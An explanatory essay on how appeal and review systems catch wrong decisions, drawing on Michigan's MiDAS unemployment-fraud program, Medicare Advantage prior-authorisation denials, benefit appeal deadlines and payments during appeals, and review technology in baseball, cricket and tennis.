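Michigan is one of the few places where an agency later checked thousands of decisions that nobody had appealed. From October 2013 to August 2015, its unemployment agency used a program called MiDAS to find and penalise fraud. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions*, from a lawsuit over the system, describes it as "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". The program followed "logic trees", fixed rules that the agency had supplied.

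The process began when an employer's wage records did not match a person's benefit claim. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, with 10 days to answer online or 14 by post. If the claimant did not answer, MiDAS recorded that they had deliberately misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even when the claimant indicated that they had not meant to give false information. The program could not assess intent, and when staff handled cases instead, they applied the same logic trees. After such a finding, the claimant had to repay the money plus a penalty of two to four times the amount, and the state could collect from tax refunds and wages. The official in charge of the later review told the Associated Press that these penalties were the highest in the country.

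The results of that review are in the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). The combined total of 43,928 reversals comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017).

| How the agency reached the finding | Findings nobody appealed | Share reversed on review |
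|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All | 62,784 | 70% |

The better-known error rate of 93%, reported in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), comes from an earlier, partial review. That review covered mostly cases that the computer had decided alone, and it reversed 20,965 of 22,427 findings, according to Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017).

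Appeals had resolved only 4,955 fraud cases from the same period, about 7% of the total. Even if every one of those appeals had succeeded, they would have corrected about 10% of the 48,883 wrong findings. Administrative law judges reversed or modified 41% of the agency's decisions of all kinds in the year to September 2016. At that rate, appeals would have corrected between 4% and 5% of the wrong findings.

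Claimants could still owe money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, the agency concluded that people had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud. Others had never been overpaid. *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), published midway through the agency's review of the part-human cases, gives the reasons for 6,872 reversals. In 72% of them, the agency had averaged a worker's wages over a quarter and so assumed that the person had earned money in weeks without work. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, and the agency reversed such findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Some of these people may therefore have been guilty, but the agency could not prove it. In another 15%, the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information.

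The cost of an appeal cannot explain why so few people brought one. One plaintiff, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095, so a $750 appeal would have been worthwhile even with a 3% chance of success. But many claimants learned of the finding only after the 30 days for an appeal had passed. Cahoo had stopped claiming in 2013. When the agency posted its questionnaire to Cahoo's online account in 2014, Cahoo was deleting some of the agency's emails and not reading the letters in the account. The agency sent another plaintiff's questionnaires and notices to an old address.

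Those who opened the post received two different notices with the same title and form number. Neither notice explained why the agency thought the mistake was deliberate, or mentioned that the agency could accept a late appeal for a good reason. A consulting firm had advised the agency to make clear that answering the questionnaire was not voluntary, but the agency's new form left out the warning that silence would lead to a finding of fraud.

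The agency also had little financial reason to encourage appeals. MIRS News Service reported that its penalty and interest fund grew from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years. The agency announced refunds of $20.8 million in 2017, and the state later agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a lawsuit by people it had falsely accused, according to Bridge Michigan.

### Medicare Advantage denials

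Few people appeal against American health insurers either, even though most who do succeed. Medicare is the public health insurance programme for older Americans and some disabled people, and more than half of its members have a private plan called Medicare Advantage. These plans require *prior authorisation*, the insurer's approval before treatment, for many expensive services. A patient or doctor can appeal against a denial, first to the insurer.

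Insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of these denials and won at least part of what they had asked for in 80.7% of appeals. Appeals therefore overturned about 380,000 denials at least in part, while 3.6 million denials went unchallenged.

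The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) looked more closely at care after a hospital stay. Its *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* gives the figures for nursing facilities, covering 19 insurers in June 2024. The figures for rehabilitation and long-term hospitals come from a companion report, as summarised in KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care* (2026). The last column multiplies the two before it.

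| | Requests denied | Denials appealed | Appeals won | Denials reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All services, 2024 | 7.7% | 11.5% | 80.7% | 9% |
| Skilled nursing facilities | 12% | 18% | 95% | 17% |
| Inpatient rehabilitation | 54% | 31% | 43% | 13% |
| Long-term care hospitals | 65% | 36% | 36% | 13% |

The nursing-facility figures strongly suggest that some wrong denials were never overturned. Even if patients with the best cases appealed first and all the losing appeals came from the weakest third, that third would still have won 85% of the time. It seems unlikely that slightly weaker cases would have had no chance, especially if illness or paperwork stopped many patients from appealing. But nobody knows how quickly the chance of success dropped, so we can't tell from these figures how many of the 82% of denials that weren't appealed were wrong.

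Not every reversal proves an error, since some appeals supply a document that the first request lacked. KFF also suggests that insurers may grant appeals to avoid the next stage, where an independent reviewer decides. If that reviewer disagrees with the insurer, the plan's public quality rating suffers. An insurer that expects few appeals can afford to grant most of them.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that in 2025 the largest insurers denied 12% of standard requests in Medicare Advantage and overturned 67% of the denials that people appealed. These newer figures omit the most useful number, how many people appealed, because the rules did not require insurers to publish it. The 2024 figures used a different sample and method, so the difference between the two overturn rates is not evidence of a decline.

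How much algorithms contribute to these denials is still in dispute. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) describes a lawsuit against UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth, in which patients' families allege that the companies used an artificial intelligence program, nH Predict, to deny care. The company has said that naviHealth does not make coverage denials, according to Becker's *Judge orders UnitedHealth to hand over documents in AI coverage denial case*. The judge ordered UnitedHealth to produce many of the documents the families had requested. The *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion* (2026) shows that in August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the companies could add a new defence.

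The inspector general found that naviHealth processed half of the nursing-facility requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests themselves and 9% for other contractors. Insurers reversed 97% of its denials on appeal. It also denied 73% of long-term hospital requests and 68% of rehabilitation requests, according to Becker's *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*. These figures don't isolate the effect of naviHealth's software, and the company may have received different kinds of requests than the others did. A bill before Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many denials they issue with the help of such technology.

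### Ways to lower the cost

The simplest measure is to abolish the fee, but this helps only where one is charged. An agency that wants some deterrent can refund the fee to people who win, just as a player who wins a challenge keeps it. A refundable fee of $200 costs someone with an 80% chance of success $40 on average and someone with a 20% chance $160, but both must still find the $200 before they can appeal.

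Free advice does more, because it can both lower the cost and raise the chance of success. An adviser who gets the cleaner's medical records for nothing saves $50, enough to make the appeal worthwhile. If the adviser also knows which record to send, and this raises the chance of success to 75%, the expected gain increases from $720 to $900. The food assistance experiment suggests that practical help matters as well as information. Advisers can also tell people with hopeless cases not to appeal.

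Reducing the number of stages helps people who would give up between them. Suppose the agency's own reconsideration would not correct some wrong refusals, and only the tribunal could. If three in four of the claimants affected ask for reconsideration, and three in four of those go on to the tribunal, 44% never reach it. But reconsideration may settle simple mistakes without the strain of a hearing, and removing it would send those cases to the tribunal too.

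Shavell's 2010 article proposes letting people choose between going straight to a full appeal and first asking the court for a *discretionary review*, a cheaper look at whether the case deserves a full appeal. In Shavell's example, a full appeal costs society $100,000, a review costs $20,000 and a reversal is worth $250,000. The review will show that the chance of reversal is either 10% or 90%. A case then merits a review if its initial chance of reversal is between about 23% and 69%, and a direct appeal if the chance is higher. The appellant should choose because they have the best early idea of that chance. Shavell found no legal system that offered both routes. Welfare agencies would have to adapt the idea, because in Shavell's model an unsuccessful review ends the case, which would be harsh on a claimant who had not yet found an adviser.

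Automatic referral means that claimants don't have to request the next stage of an appeal themselves. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial on appeal, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. Medicaid managed care plans, which cover people on low incomes, and plans on the federal insurance marketplace have no such step. In 2025, large insurers overturned 67% of appealed denials in Medicare Advantage, 47% in Medicaid managed care and 43% on the marketplace. According to KFF, the inspector general has suggested that the prospect of outside review makes insurers check their denials more carefully, although the patients and services also differ between these markets. Referral happens only after a first appeal, so it does not directly affect the nearly nine in ten denials that nobody appeals.

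An agency could also pay a fixed sum to everyone who wins. A payment of $100 would raise the cleaner's expected gain by $60, to $780, and make the appeal worth bringing, though the cleaner would still need the $450 in advance. The payment would add only $20 for someone with a 20% chance of winning, whereas a $100 grant to every appellant would encourage good and bad cases equally. If the payment came out of the agency's own budget, it would also give the agency a reason to avoid mistakes. But the agency might fight harder to avoid losing, or concede claims it had rightly refused to save the cost of defending them.

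### Cheap appeals and crowded reviewers

The main objection to making appeals easy to bring is that reviewers can hear only a limited number, and a chatbot can now draft an appeal in minutes. Suppose an agency issues 1,000 refusals a month, of which 300 are wrong, and its reviewers can handle 200 appeals. At first people appeal against 90 of the wrong refusals and 60 of the right ones. The reviewers hear all 150 and correct 90 errors. Then drafting comes to take almost no effort, and people appeal against 240 wrong refusals and 460 right ones. If the reviewers hear 200 of these 700 at random, they will correct about 69 errors, fewer than before, even though more people with good cases have appealed.

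The result depends on how many hearings the reviewers can hold. With 263 a month, they would correct as many errors as before, and with 700 they would correct 240. A quick first reading would also help if the readers could identify the stronger cases.

Medicare Advantage appeals have become more common, but the timing does not clearly point to AI as the cause. The share of denials appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.7% in 2023, then fell to 11.5% in 2024, when chatbots were already widely available. The number of appeals still grew by about a quarter in 2024, from roughly 373,000 to 472,000, because insurers denied more requests. The 2025 figures omit the share appealed, so they cannot show whether AI drafting has changed it since.

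AI drafting also removes only part of the burden of appealing. It would save the cleaner an evening of filling in the form, but the cleaner would still lose a day's pay to attend a hearing and have to pay for childcare. It can also add work for reviewers if the draft is long or invents facts. But if an agency restricts drafting tools while using software to issue its own decisions, claimants will have to respond by hand to decisions made in bulk. MiDAS, for example, usually made its fraud findings overnight, in batches.

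Appeals against the same kind of decision do not always need separate hearings. By May 2017, Michigan's practice of averaging wages accounted for nearly 5,000 of the reversals in its part-human cases. An early ruling against the practice could have settled most of these cases together, including those of people who had never opened the notice.

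## Setting deadlines and deciding what happens while an appeal waits

The designer of an appeal system has to decide how long people have to appeal, how long the review may take, and whether the first decision takes effect in the meantime. Many of the people whom Michigan wrongly accused of fraud learned of the finding only after their 30 days to appeal had run out. Whether a decision takes effect during the review hardly matters in baseball, because the game stops for the 15 seconds or so that a review takes, but it matters more to a benefit claimant, who may wait most of a year.

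### Why players get only seconds

Players have roughly two seconds to challenge a call in baseball and 15 in cricket, with a prompt after ten. If a runner is trying to steal a base, baseball players may wait until the play ends, according to MLB's *Everything you need to know about the new ABS Challenge System*. Tennis sets no fixed time limit, but under the ITF's *2026 Rules of Tennis*, the umpire may refuse a request that does not come "in a timely manner". The rules also require a player who doubts a call during a rally to stop playing after at most one more return. A player who stops and is wrong loses the point as well as the challenge.

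Even professional tennis players can miss the rule that they must stop the point to get a call reviewed. According to the tennis site Open Court, the American Taylor Fritz played on in August 2024 after an electronic system failed to call a ball out. The umpire admitted thinking the ball was out too, but Fritz had not stopped the point to get the call reviewed.

Baseball's window is short mainly to keep out advice. According to NBC Sports' *MLB's new ABS challenge system explained*, players get no time to wait for a coach or teammate to shout something. The window also closes before the league's delayed pitch data reach the dugout. Cricket's longer window is why it needs separate bans on outside signals and early replays. The ECB's *Decision Review System* (2026), which governs matches in England and Wales, also lets players ask the umpire one question before they decide. They may ask whether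 an LBW decision assumed that the batter made no genuine attempt to play the ball, because that assumption changes how the tracking results count.

A limit of "roughly" two seconds leaves room for argument. In the first week of the 2026 season, Minnesota manager Derek Shelton insisted that a Baltimore pitcher had waited too long before making a successful challenge. Kotaku (2026) reported that the umpires threw Shelton out of the game, the first ejection over an ABS challenge.

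### A deadline that passed before the evidence arrived

In Korea's top baseball league, the tracking system calls every pitch and relays the result to the umpire's earpiece, and the umpire announces it. On April 14, 2024, the NC Dinos were pitching to the Samsung Lions with two out in the third inning and a runner on first. Dinos pitcher Lee Jae-hak threw a fastball over the outer part of the plate. The system called a strike, but umpire Moon Seong-hoon announced a ball.

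The Dinos' manager, Kang In-kwon, could follow the system's calls on a tablet in the dugout, but the tablet used the stadium's crowded Wi-Fi. A club official said the delay was usually between 20 seconds and a minute (Bulley, 2024, *Robot ump, human error and a hot mic*). By the time Kang came out to protest, Lee Jae-hak had thrown three more pitches.

The umpires conferred, and the crew chief, Lee Min-ho, then told the crowd that Moon had heard "ball" in the earpiece and that the system's monitor showed a strike, but that the call would stand because a team had to appeal before the next pitch. He was lying about what Moon had heard. A broadcast microphone had picked up Lee Min-ho telling Moon to claim to have heard "ball", as "the only way we can get out of this", according to The Korea Times' *Baseball league removes umpires from assignments* (2024). The league confirmed that the system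 had called a strike. It fired Lee Min-ho and suspended Moon and the third-base umpire for three months without pay.

The umpires were punished for lying, but the protest would have failed because of the deadline even if they had been honest. The deadline was sensible because later pitches depended on the count, so undoing the call would have meant undoing them too. But the time to appeal ran from the pitch, and the team's evidence came later. American baseball creates this gap on purpose so that players rely on their own eyes, whereas in Korea it was accidental and blocked the only people with a reason to object.

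The league chose to deliver the evidence sooner instead of lengthening the window. It gave all ten clubs an earpiece that relays each call to the dugout at the same moment the umpire hears it, according to The Korea Times' *KBO gives clubs in-ear devices* (2024). A team must still object before the next pitch, or within 20 seconds if the pitch ended the inning. The league also allowed its own official at the ground to step in whenever the umpire's call differs from the system's, so a correction no longer depends on a team noticing the error.

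Benefit deadlines can fail in the same way. A British claimant normally has one month to ask for a mandatory reconsideration and, after the result, another month to appeal to the tribunal, though both bodies can accept late requests for a good reason. A hospital may take longer than that to send its records. The agency can start the time limit when it hands over the claimant's file, or let the claimant lodge a one-line appeal in time and send evidence later. It could also send a reminder before the deadline, like cricket's prompt.

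### Corrections that cannot restart play

Even an immediate reversal can come too late to undo the damage. When a tennis official wrongly calls a ball "out", the players stop, and a reversal cannot resume the rally. Under the ITF's rules, the umpire must decide whether the call hindered either player. If it did, the players replay the point; otherwise, the player who hit the ball wins it. *Procedures ELC Lite systems* (2023), a guide to simpler line-calling technology, makes this decision depend on whether the opponent had "a play" on the ball.

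Neither replaying the point nor awarding it exactly restores what a player loses to a wrong call. Suppose a server hits a shot into the corner that gives her a 90% chance of winning the rally, and an official wrongly calls it out. If she normally wins 65% of points on serve, a replay leaves her chance 25 percentage points lower than it was before the call. Awarding her the point raises it to 100%, which is 10 percentage points too high. Choosing between the two is also awkward in front of a crowd. Almog and colleagues found that officials began calling more close balls in once players could challenge, and this awkwardness may be why.

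Cricket has a similar gap. When a review changes "out" to "not out", the batter stays in, but the batting side loses any runs it might have scored from that ball, according to the ICC's *Men's Test Match Appendix D Decision Review System (DRS)*. Changing "not out" to "out" is simpler, because the umpires can cancel whatever happened after the dismissal. In baseball, a catcher who hears "ball four" may stop trying to throw out a runner. If ABS then changes the call to a strike, the umpire may send the runner back, ESPN reported.

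These rules are all meant to reconstruct what would have happened without the mistake, which is often possible after a few seconds but usually not after several months without an income.

### Benefits that stop before the hearing

American law has dealt with this problem since the Supreme Court decided *Goldberg v. Kelly* in 1970. In that case, New York City gave welfare recipients seven days' notice before cutting off their benefits. They could ask a senior official to review the file and could send a written statement, but they could not appear in person. If the official agreed with the decision, payments stopped at once. A full hearing came later, and recipients who won it received all the payments they had missed. State rules called for the hearing within 10 working days and a decision within 12 more, but officials did not keep to those limits.

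Back pay would not have returned the family home of Angela Velez, one of the plaintiffs. She was a single parent of four who lost it because she could not pay the rent after the benefit stopped, according to Hearing Voices' *Your Constitutional Rights!*.

The Court ruled that the city had to hold a hearing before stopping welfare payments. Stopping them first might deprive an eligible person of "the very means by which to live while he waits", and someone searching for food and rent money would struggle to fight an agency. The hearing could be informal, but the city had to tell recipients its reasons and let them speak in person, question hostile witnesses and bring a lawyer. No one who had helped make the original decision could be in charge of the hearing. A state that preferred to hold only one hearing could keep paying until a full one was over.

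The majority accepted that agencies would probably never recover what they paid to ineligible people in the meantime, but thought that prompt hearings would keep the sums down. Justice Hugo Black objected in dissent that the government would have to go on paying even people who were deliberately defrauding it.

Six years later the Court declined to extend the rule to disability insurance. George Eldridge's payments had stopped in 1972 after a state agency decided that Eldridge was no longer disabled. Justice Powell (1976), in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, set out three factors that American courts still use to decide how much procedure a person must get:

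- the private interest at stake
- the risk of a wrong decision under the existing procedure, and how much further safeguards would reduce it
- the public interest, including the cost of those safeguards

On the first, Powell reasoned that disability insurance does not depend on need, so recipients may have savings, a partner's wages or welfare to fall back on. He conceded that the hardship could still be significant, since a final decision took more than a year. On the second, he thought medical reports were easier to judge on paper than a dispute about someone's honesty. On the third, he expected almost everyone to appeal if payments continued until the hearing, and thought the cost might eventually come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

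The two sides also disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Eldridge's supporters cited a reversal rate of 58.6% among reconsideration decisions that people had appealed. Powell preferred to count reversals as a share of all decisions against recipients, which gave 12.2%, or 3.3% without the reversals at the reconsideration stage, where half of the cases took two months or less. The first figure is an overturn rate, so it has the faults described earlier. The other two count every decision that nobody appealed as correct, so they could badly understate the error rate.

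### The three factors when software stops a benefit

Suppose a computer program checks a means-tested benefit against wage records and stops the payment when they don't match. The claimant's interest is as strong as in *Goldberg*, because the benefit pays for food and rent. The risk of error depends on the program, but an agency should not assume it is small, because Michigan reversed 85% of the fraud findings that its computer had made alone and that claimants had not appealed.

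How much a hearing would help depends on the kind of error. If the program has matched the wrong person's wages, the agency could expose the mistake just as well by sending the claimant the data and asking for a reply. If the program has inferred that the claimant meant to deceive, the decision depends on credibility, so the claimant needs to speak to someone. But a program can stop thousands of payments overnight, and holding a separate hearing for each might overwhelm the agency. The agency could hold fewer hearings by first writing to everyone affected and restoring the payments of those who show an obvious error.

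In *Mathews*, the Court approved the procedure partly because Eldridge had received the proposed decision, the reasons and a chance to reply before his payments stopped. The ruling therefore does not permit a program to stop payments first and write to recipients afterwards.

The factors can be put into a rough formula for a person who appeals. Let *p* be the probability that the decision to stop the benefit is wrong, *H* the lasting harm to an eligible person who goes without it during the wait, and *U* the money that the agency would pay an ineligible person and never get back. Leaving aside the cost of the review itself, continuing the payments does more good than harm if

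*pH* > (1 − *p*)*U*, or *p* > *U* / (*H* + *U*)

A benefit of $250 a week paid over a 40-week wait comes to $10,000. If the agency can recover 20% of that from an ineligible person, *U* is $8,000. The agency should then continue paying a claimant with savings, whose lasting harm would be $1,000, only if the decision is more than 89% likely to be wrong. If the claimant would lose a home and the harm would be $24,000, a 25% chance is enough. The courts' distinction between welfare and disability insurance follows the same logic, although some disability recipients are poorer than the average recipient Powell had in mind.

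### How long people wait

In Britain, social security and child support appeals closed between April and June 2026 had taken an average of 37 weeks, three more than a year earlier, according to the official *Tribunal Statistics Quarterly* (2026). Claimants won 60% of the cases that reached a hearing, and 67% of those about Personal Independence Payment (PIP), the main disability benefit for working-age adults.

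That average covers people who appealed some time ago. New appeals rose by 55% to 46,000 in the quarter, but the tribunal closed only 31,000, leaving 129,000 open. At that pace, it would need about a year to clear the backlog even if nobody else appealed. For PIP, the reconsideration before an appeal adds an average of 79 days, so the whole challenge took around 11 months in early 2026, according to Benefits and Work's *Appeal waiting times rise to eight months as backlog builds* (2026).

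Child support reviews that Australia's Administrative Review Tribunal finished in July 2026 had taken a median of 28 weeks, and one in ten had taken more than a year (ART, 2026). The tribunal changed the decision in 26% of the child support reviews it finished that month.

Countries differ in whether they keep paying claimants during an appeal. A British claimant who loses PIP receives no PIP payments while the appeal is pending, but gets the arrears if the appeal succeeds. The United States has partly reversed the result of *Mathews* by legislation. Since 1983, people who lose disability insurance because the agency thinks they have recovered can choose to keep their payments until an administrative law judge decides. They have 60 days to appeal but generally only 10 to ask for continued payment, and they may have to repay the money if they lose. Someone who appeals on day 30 can still get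 a hearing but may have to live without the benefit until then.

The cost of delay grows faster than the sum withheld. Suppose an agency wrongly stops a benefit of $250 a week. The claimant cuts spending by $125 a week, borrows the other $125 at 30% annual interest, and after the first month starts paying late-rent charges of $30 a month.

| | Corrected after a week | Corrected after a year |
|---|---|---|
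| Benefit withheld, then repaid | $250 | $13,000 |
| Interest on borrowing | less than $1 | about $975 |
| Late-rent charges | $0 | $330 |
| Loss that back pay leaves | less than $1 | about $1,305 |

The year-long wait is 52 times as long as the week-long one, but the lasting loss is well over a thousand times as large. The table also leaves out what the claimant gave up to save $6,500, and assumes the landlord is patient. Both cases would count equally in the correction share. An agency should therefore also publish the share of wrong decisions it corrects within a month, so that it gets less credit for reversals that come after the claimant has moved out.

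### Loans and homes lost during the wait

Credit applicants can run out of time much sooner. Suppose the applicant whose file included someone else's car loan is buying a house, and the seller has allowed 30 days to arrange a mortgage. The lender refuses on day 12, and the applicant gets the file and disputes the entry on day 15. An American credit bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. If it takes all 30, it removes the loan on day 45, and a lender that needs another week approves the mortgage on day 52. By then the seller may have sold to someone else. If the bureau had taken a week, the approval would have come on day 29.

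Mortgage lenders can often pay for a *rapid rescore*, which updates a file within days once there is proof of an error. Borrowers cannot order one themselves, so they need a lender that still wants their business.

An agency that suspends a decision to stop a benefit during an appeal only has to keep paying, but a lender that suspended a refusal would have to lend money to someone it had not approved. The lender can instead hold its quoted interest rate and put the corrected application at the front of the queue. Repossession is different because the borrower already has the home. If a lender's records wrongly show missed payments, waiting for the dispute to end costs the lender some interest and perhaps some unpaid instalments, but a sale may be impossible to undo.

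Pausing debt recovery is also cheap. At 4% interest, waiting 40 weeks to collect $5,000 costs an agency about $154, plus the risk that the person becomes less able to pay. Taking the money from the person's wages in the meantime could cost them far more. The US Social Security Administration generally holds off collecting an alleged overpayment if the recipient disputes it within 30 days.

### Who benefits when every decision waits

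Continuing a benefit during an appeal is more expensive than stopping it, and it changes who appeals. Suppose an agency stops paying 1,000 people a benefit of $250 a week, and 200 of those decisions are wrong. Appeals take 40 weeks, and the reviewers make no mistakes.

| | Payments stop at once | Payments continue for those who appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions appealed | 100 | 160 |
| Correct decisions appealed | 80 | 480 |
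| Correction share | 50% | 80% |
| Paid during the wait to eligible people | $0 | $1.6 million |
| Paid during the wait to ineligible people | $0 | $4.8 million |

Pausing the decisions helps more eligible people than the extra payments suggest, because 60 of them would otherwise have given up. But it gives ineligible people up to $10,000 each for filing a form, even if they have no chance of winning. If the agency recovers 20% of the $4.8 million, it loses $3.84 million.

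The increase from 180 appeals to 640 also lengthens the wait, because the same reviewers would need more than three times as long to hear them all. Longer waits make a hopeless appeal more profitable, which attracts still more of them. If the agency could decide all 640 appeals in four weeks, it would pay ineligible people $480,000 instead of $4.8 million, and far fewer of them would bother to appeal. An agency that wants to pause its decisions during appeals should therefore hire the extra reviewers first.

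Making losers repay discourages weak appeals, but it can frighten off people with good cases. A claimant who is 70% sure of winning still faces a 30% chance of owing $10,000. The agency could limit repayment to people who knew they were not entitled, but it would then have to prove that they knew.

A quick initial review would avoid much of this. The agency would keep paying everyone who appeals for, say, three weeks, while a reviewer who had no part in the decision checked whether each claimant had a plausible case. After that, it would keep paying only those who did. If the reviewer found a plausible case for 150 of the 160 eligible appellants and 100 of the 480 ineligible ones, payments to ineligible people would fall from $4.8 million to about $1.3 million. Ten eligible people would lose their income after three weeks, and they should get full hearings first.

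## Choosing who decides the appeal and how far they defer

A reviewer can decide a case afresh, or reverse a decision only if it was clearly wrong. Lawyers call this choice the *standard of review*. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 60% chance that an agency wrongly refused someone a benefit. A reviewer deciding afresh would grant the benefit, but one who can correct only clear mistakes would let the refusal stand. Baseball and cricket both use Hawk-Eye to review their officials' decisions, but they have chosen opposite standards.

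### A pitch decided afresh

Once a player challenges a call under MLB's rules, the umpire's opinion carries no weight. Suppose a pitch crosses the plate at belt height with its centre 9.90 inches from the middle. The strike zone ends 8.5 inches from the middle and the ball has a radius of 1.45 inches, so the ball overlaps the zone by 0.05 inches. Any contact with the zone makes the pitch a strike, so ABS overturns the call if the umpire called a ball and the catcher challenges, and upholds it if the umpire called a strike and the batter challenges.

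That overlap is smaller than the system's usual error. Wang and colleagues cite league officials who put the median error at 0.17 inches. According to The Ringer's *Is MLB’s Challenge System Already Doomed?*, the league is 95% confident that a reading is within 0.39 inches. If the errors follow a bell curve, the chance that this pitch really missed the zone is nearly 40%.

Replacing the umpire's call still makes sense, because a reviewer only has to be more reliable than the first decision-maker. On a pitch this close, an umpire is probably right little more than half the time. Measurement error justifies deferring only when the first decision-maker is more likely to be right than the reviewer, perhaps because they saw or heard something that the reviewer cannot.

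### Cricket's umpire's call

In an LBW review, the tracking system uses only the position of the ball's centre to determine where the ball bounced. For the point where the ball struck the batter and its projected path to the stumps, the ICC allows a third result, *umpire's call*, when part of the ball was inside the relevant zone but its centre was outside. The umpire's decision then stands, whether it was out or not out.

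The table is for a ball heading towards the outer edge of the leg stump, the one nearest the batter's legs. It assumes that the ball bounced and struck the batter in line with the stumps, less than 2.5 metres in front of them. A cricket ball has a radius of about 36 mm.

| Where the ball's centre would pass | Tracking result | Umpire said "out" | Umpire said "not out" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 mm inside the stump's outer edge | Hitting | Out | Changed to out |
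| 20 mm outside it | Umpire's call | Out | Not out |
| 40 mm outside it | Missing | Changed to not out | Not out |

In the middle row, 16 mm of the ball would have hit the stump. If baseball had the same half-ball rule, the umpire's call would stand in a band 1.45 inches wide around the zone. The pitch described above would then be a ball or a strike depending on the umpire's original call.

A "not out" also stands, even when tracking shows a direct hit, if the ball struck the batter three metres or more from the stumps. The same applies between 2.5 and 3 metres if the ball travelled less than 40 cm after bouncing, because the system then has little of its path to project from. *Umpire's Call explained* gives the example of the Australian Aaron Finch, who was struck 290 cm from the stumps, 10 cm too close for the three-metre rule to apply.

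A team keeps its review after an umpire's call, but it can lose the review on other close results. Alex Carey got an "out" reversed in an Ashes Test because just over half the ball had bounced outside the line of leg stump. If the umpire had said "not out" and the bowling side had reviewed the decision, that side would have lost its review over a few millimetres.

The result can also depend on which decision the reviewer starts from. Suppose an umpire gives a batter out caught, but the review shows that the ball hit the pad, not the bat. The third umpire then checks for LBW, and tracking shows umpire's call. Under the ICC's rules for the 2025 Women's World Cup, the third umpire treated the LBW question as if the original decision had been "not out", so the batter stayed in. The ECB's *DRS 2026* (2026) keeps the original "out" as the starting point, so in an English domestic match the same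 batter is out.

### Measurement error as a reason to defer

In 2021 the head of the ICC's cricket committee, Anil Kumble, defended umpire's call as a way to correct clear errors while leaving the umpire in charge, "bearing in mind the element of prediction involved with the technology" (ESPNcricinfo's *ICC cricket committee makes key change to lbw reviews in DRS*). Hawk-Eye's founder, Paul Hawkins, later gave a different explanation, according to Wisden. He said umpires had opposed the system because they did not want it to make them look bad, so the ICC modelled the umpire's call band on the margin it already allowed when assessing them. He also said the tracking was far more accurate than the band's size implied, and that a sport starting from scratch would probably not need a band.

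The shape of the band supports Hawkins. Cricket's band covers only balls that narrowly hit, whereas one designed to allow for measurement error would also protect decisions on balls that narrowly miss. An "out" is overturned if tracking shows the ball missing by 1 mm, while a "not out" stands even if the ball would have hit by 35 mm. Prediction also doesn't explain the band for where the ball struck the batter, since the ball actually reached that point. The distance limits fit Kumble's argument better, because a projection becomes less certain the further it extends.

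Players object mainly that identical balls get different results. England's captain, Ben Stokes, called for the end of umpire's call in 2024, after Zak Crawley was given out and the decision stood on review. "If the ball is hitting the stumps, it is hitting the stumps," Stokes argued. In the next match, he survived because of the same rule. A defender of the rule could reply that two umpires have always been able to disagree about the same ball, but that is harder to accept when everyone has just watched a replay of where the ball was going.

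The ICC has kept the rule but changed the wicket zone. It widened the zone in 2016, raised it to the top of the bails (the small pieces of wood on the stumps) in 2021, and made it follow the actual outline of the stumps and bails in 2025. The first two changes let tracking overturn more "not out" decisions.

The animations viewers see in both sports show no margin of error. Academic critics, whose work appears on Cardiff University's *Hawk Eye Debate*, want such reconstructions to carry confidence levels and "health warnings", because people can mistake them for an exact record of what happened. According to Hawkins, tennis graphics show a ball that was 0 mm in as 1 mm in, so that viewers can see the gap. The baseball fans Wang and colleagues interviewed said they trusted ABS because of its animation. One thought the system "99% accurate", although the league had published no official performance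 figures. A risk score printed to two decimal places could have the same effect on an official reviewing a benefit claim.

### Whether the machine should call every pitch

Baseball trusts ABS to settle every challenge, so it could let ABS make every call. The Ringer suggests that the challenge system may lead to this by working so well that fans wonder why the league limits the number of correct calls. Full automation would protect teams that have run out of challenges from umpires' mistakes, and teams would no longer need to save challenges.

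It would also treat players more equally. Savard, in *The MLB's Automated Ball-Strike System*, cites some evidence that umpires give veteran pitchers a wider strike zone, and argues that the league's partnerships with betting companies make avoidable errors harder to defend. Savard expects the umpires' union to resist, but according to The Ringer, resistance may be weaker than it was in tennis because baseball would still need plate umpires for other decisions.

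Part of the case for challenges is that they leave room for skill. Catchers practise *framing*, which means catching a borderline pitch so that it looks like a strike. Full automation would make framing useless, but under the challenge system a catcher can try to fool the batter as well as the umpire. Lee and colleagues asked 32 viewers of a league with full automation what challenges would add. The viewers said that framing would survive and that they could watch players decide when to challenge. The sample was tiny and came from the researchers' own networks.

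Challenges were also the most popular option in larger surveys. In May 2023, 60% of Triple-A players and coaches preferred challenges, 24% preferred umpires alone and 16% preferred full automation, according to The Ringer. The 2024 poll mentioned earlier, which covered Triple-A players and field staff according to Michigan Public (2025), found half as much support for full automation as in 2023, but more for umpires alone. Fans at spring training in 2025 preferred challenges to umpires alone by 69% to 31%, but the question did not include full automation.

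Allowing more challenges would correct more errors without full automation, but fans don't seem to want many interruptions. Of fans surveyed at Triple-A games, 71% thought four or fewer challenges per game was ideal. Games had more than four challenges 70% of the time when each team was given three, and 38% of the time when each was given two.

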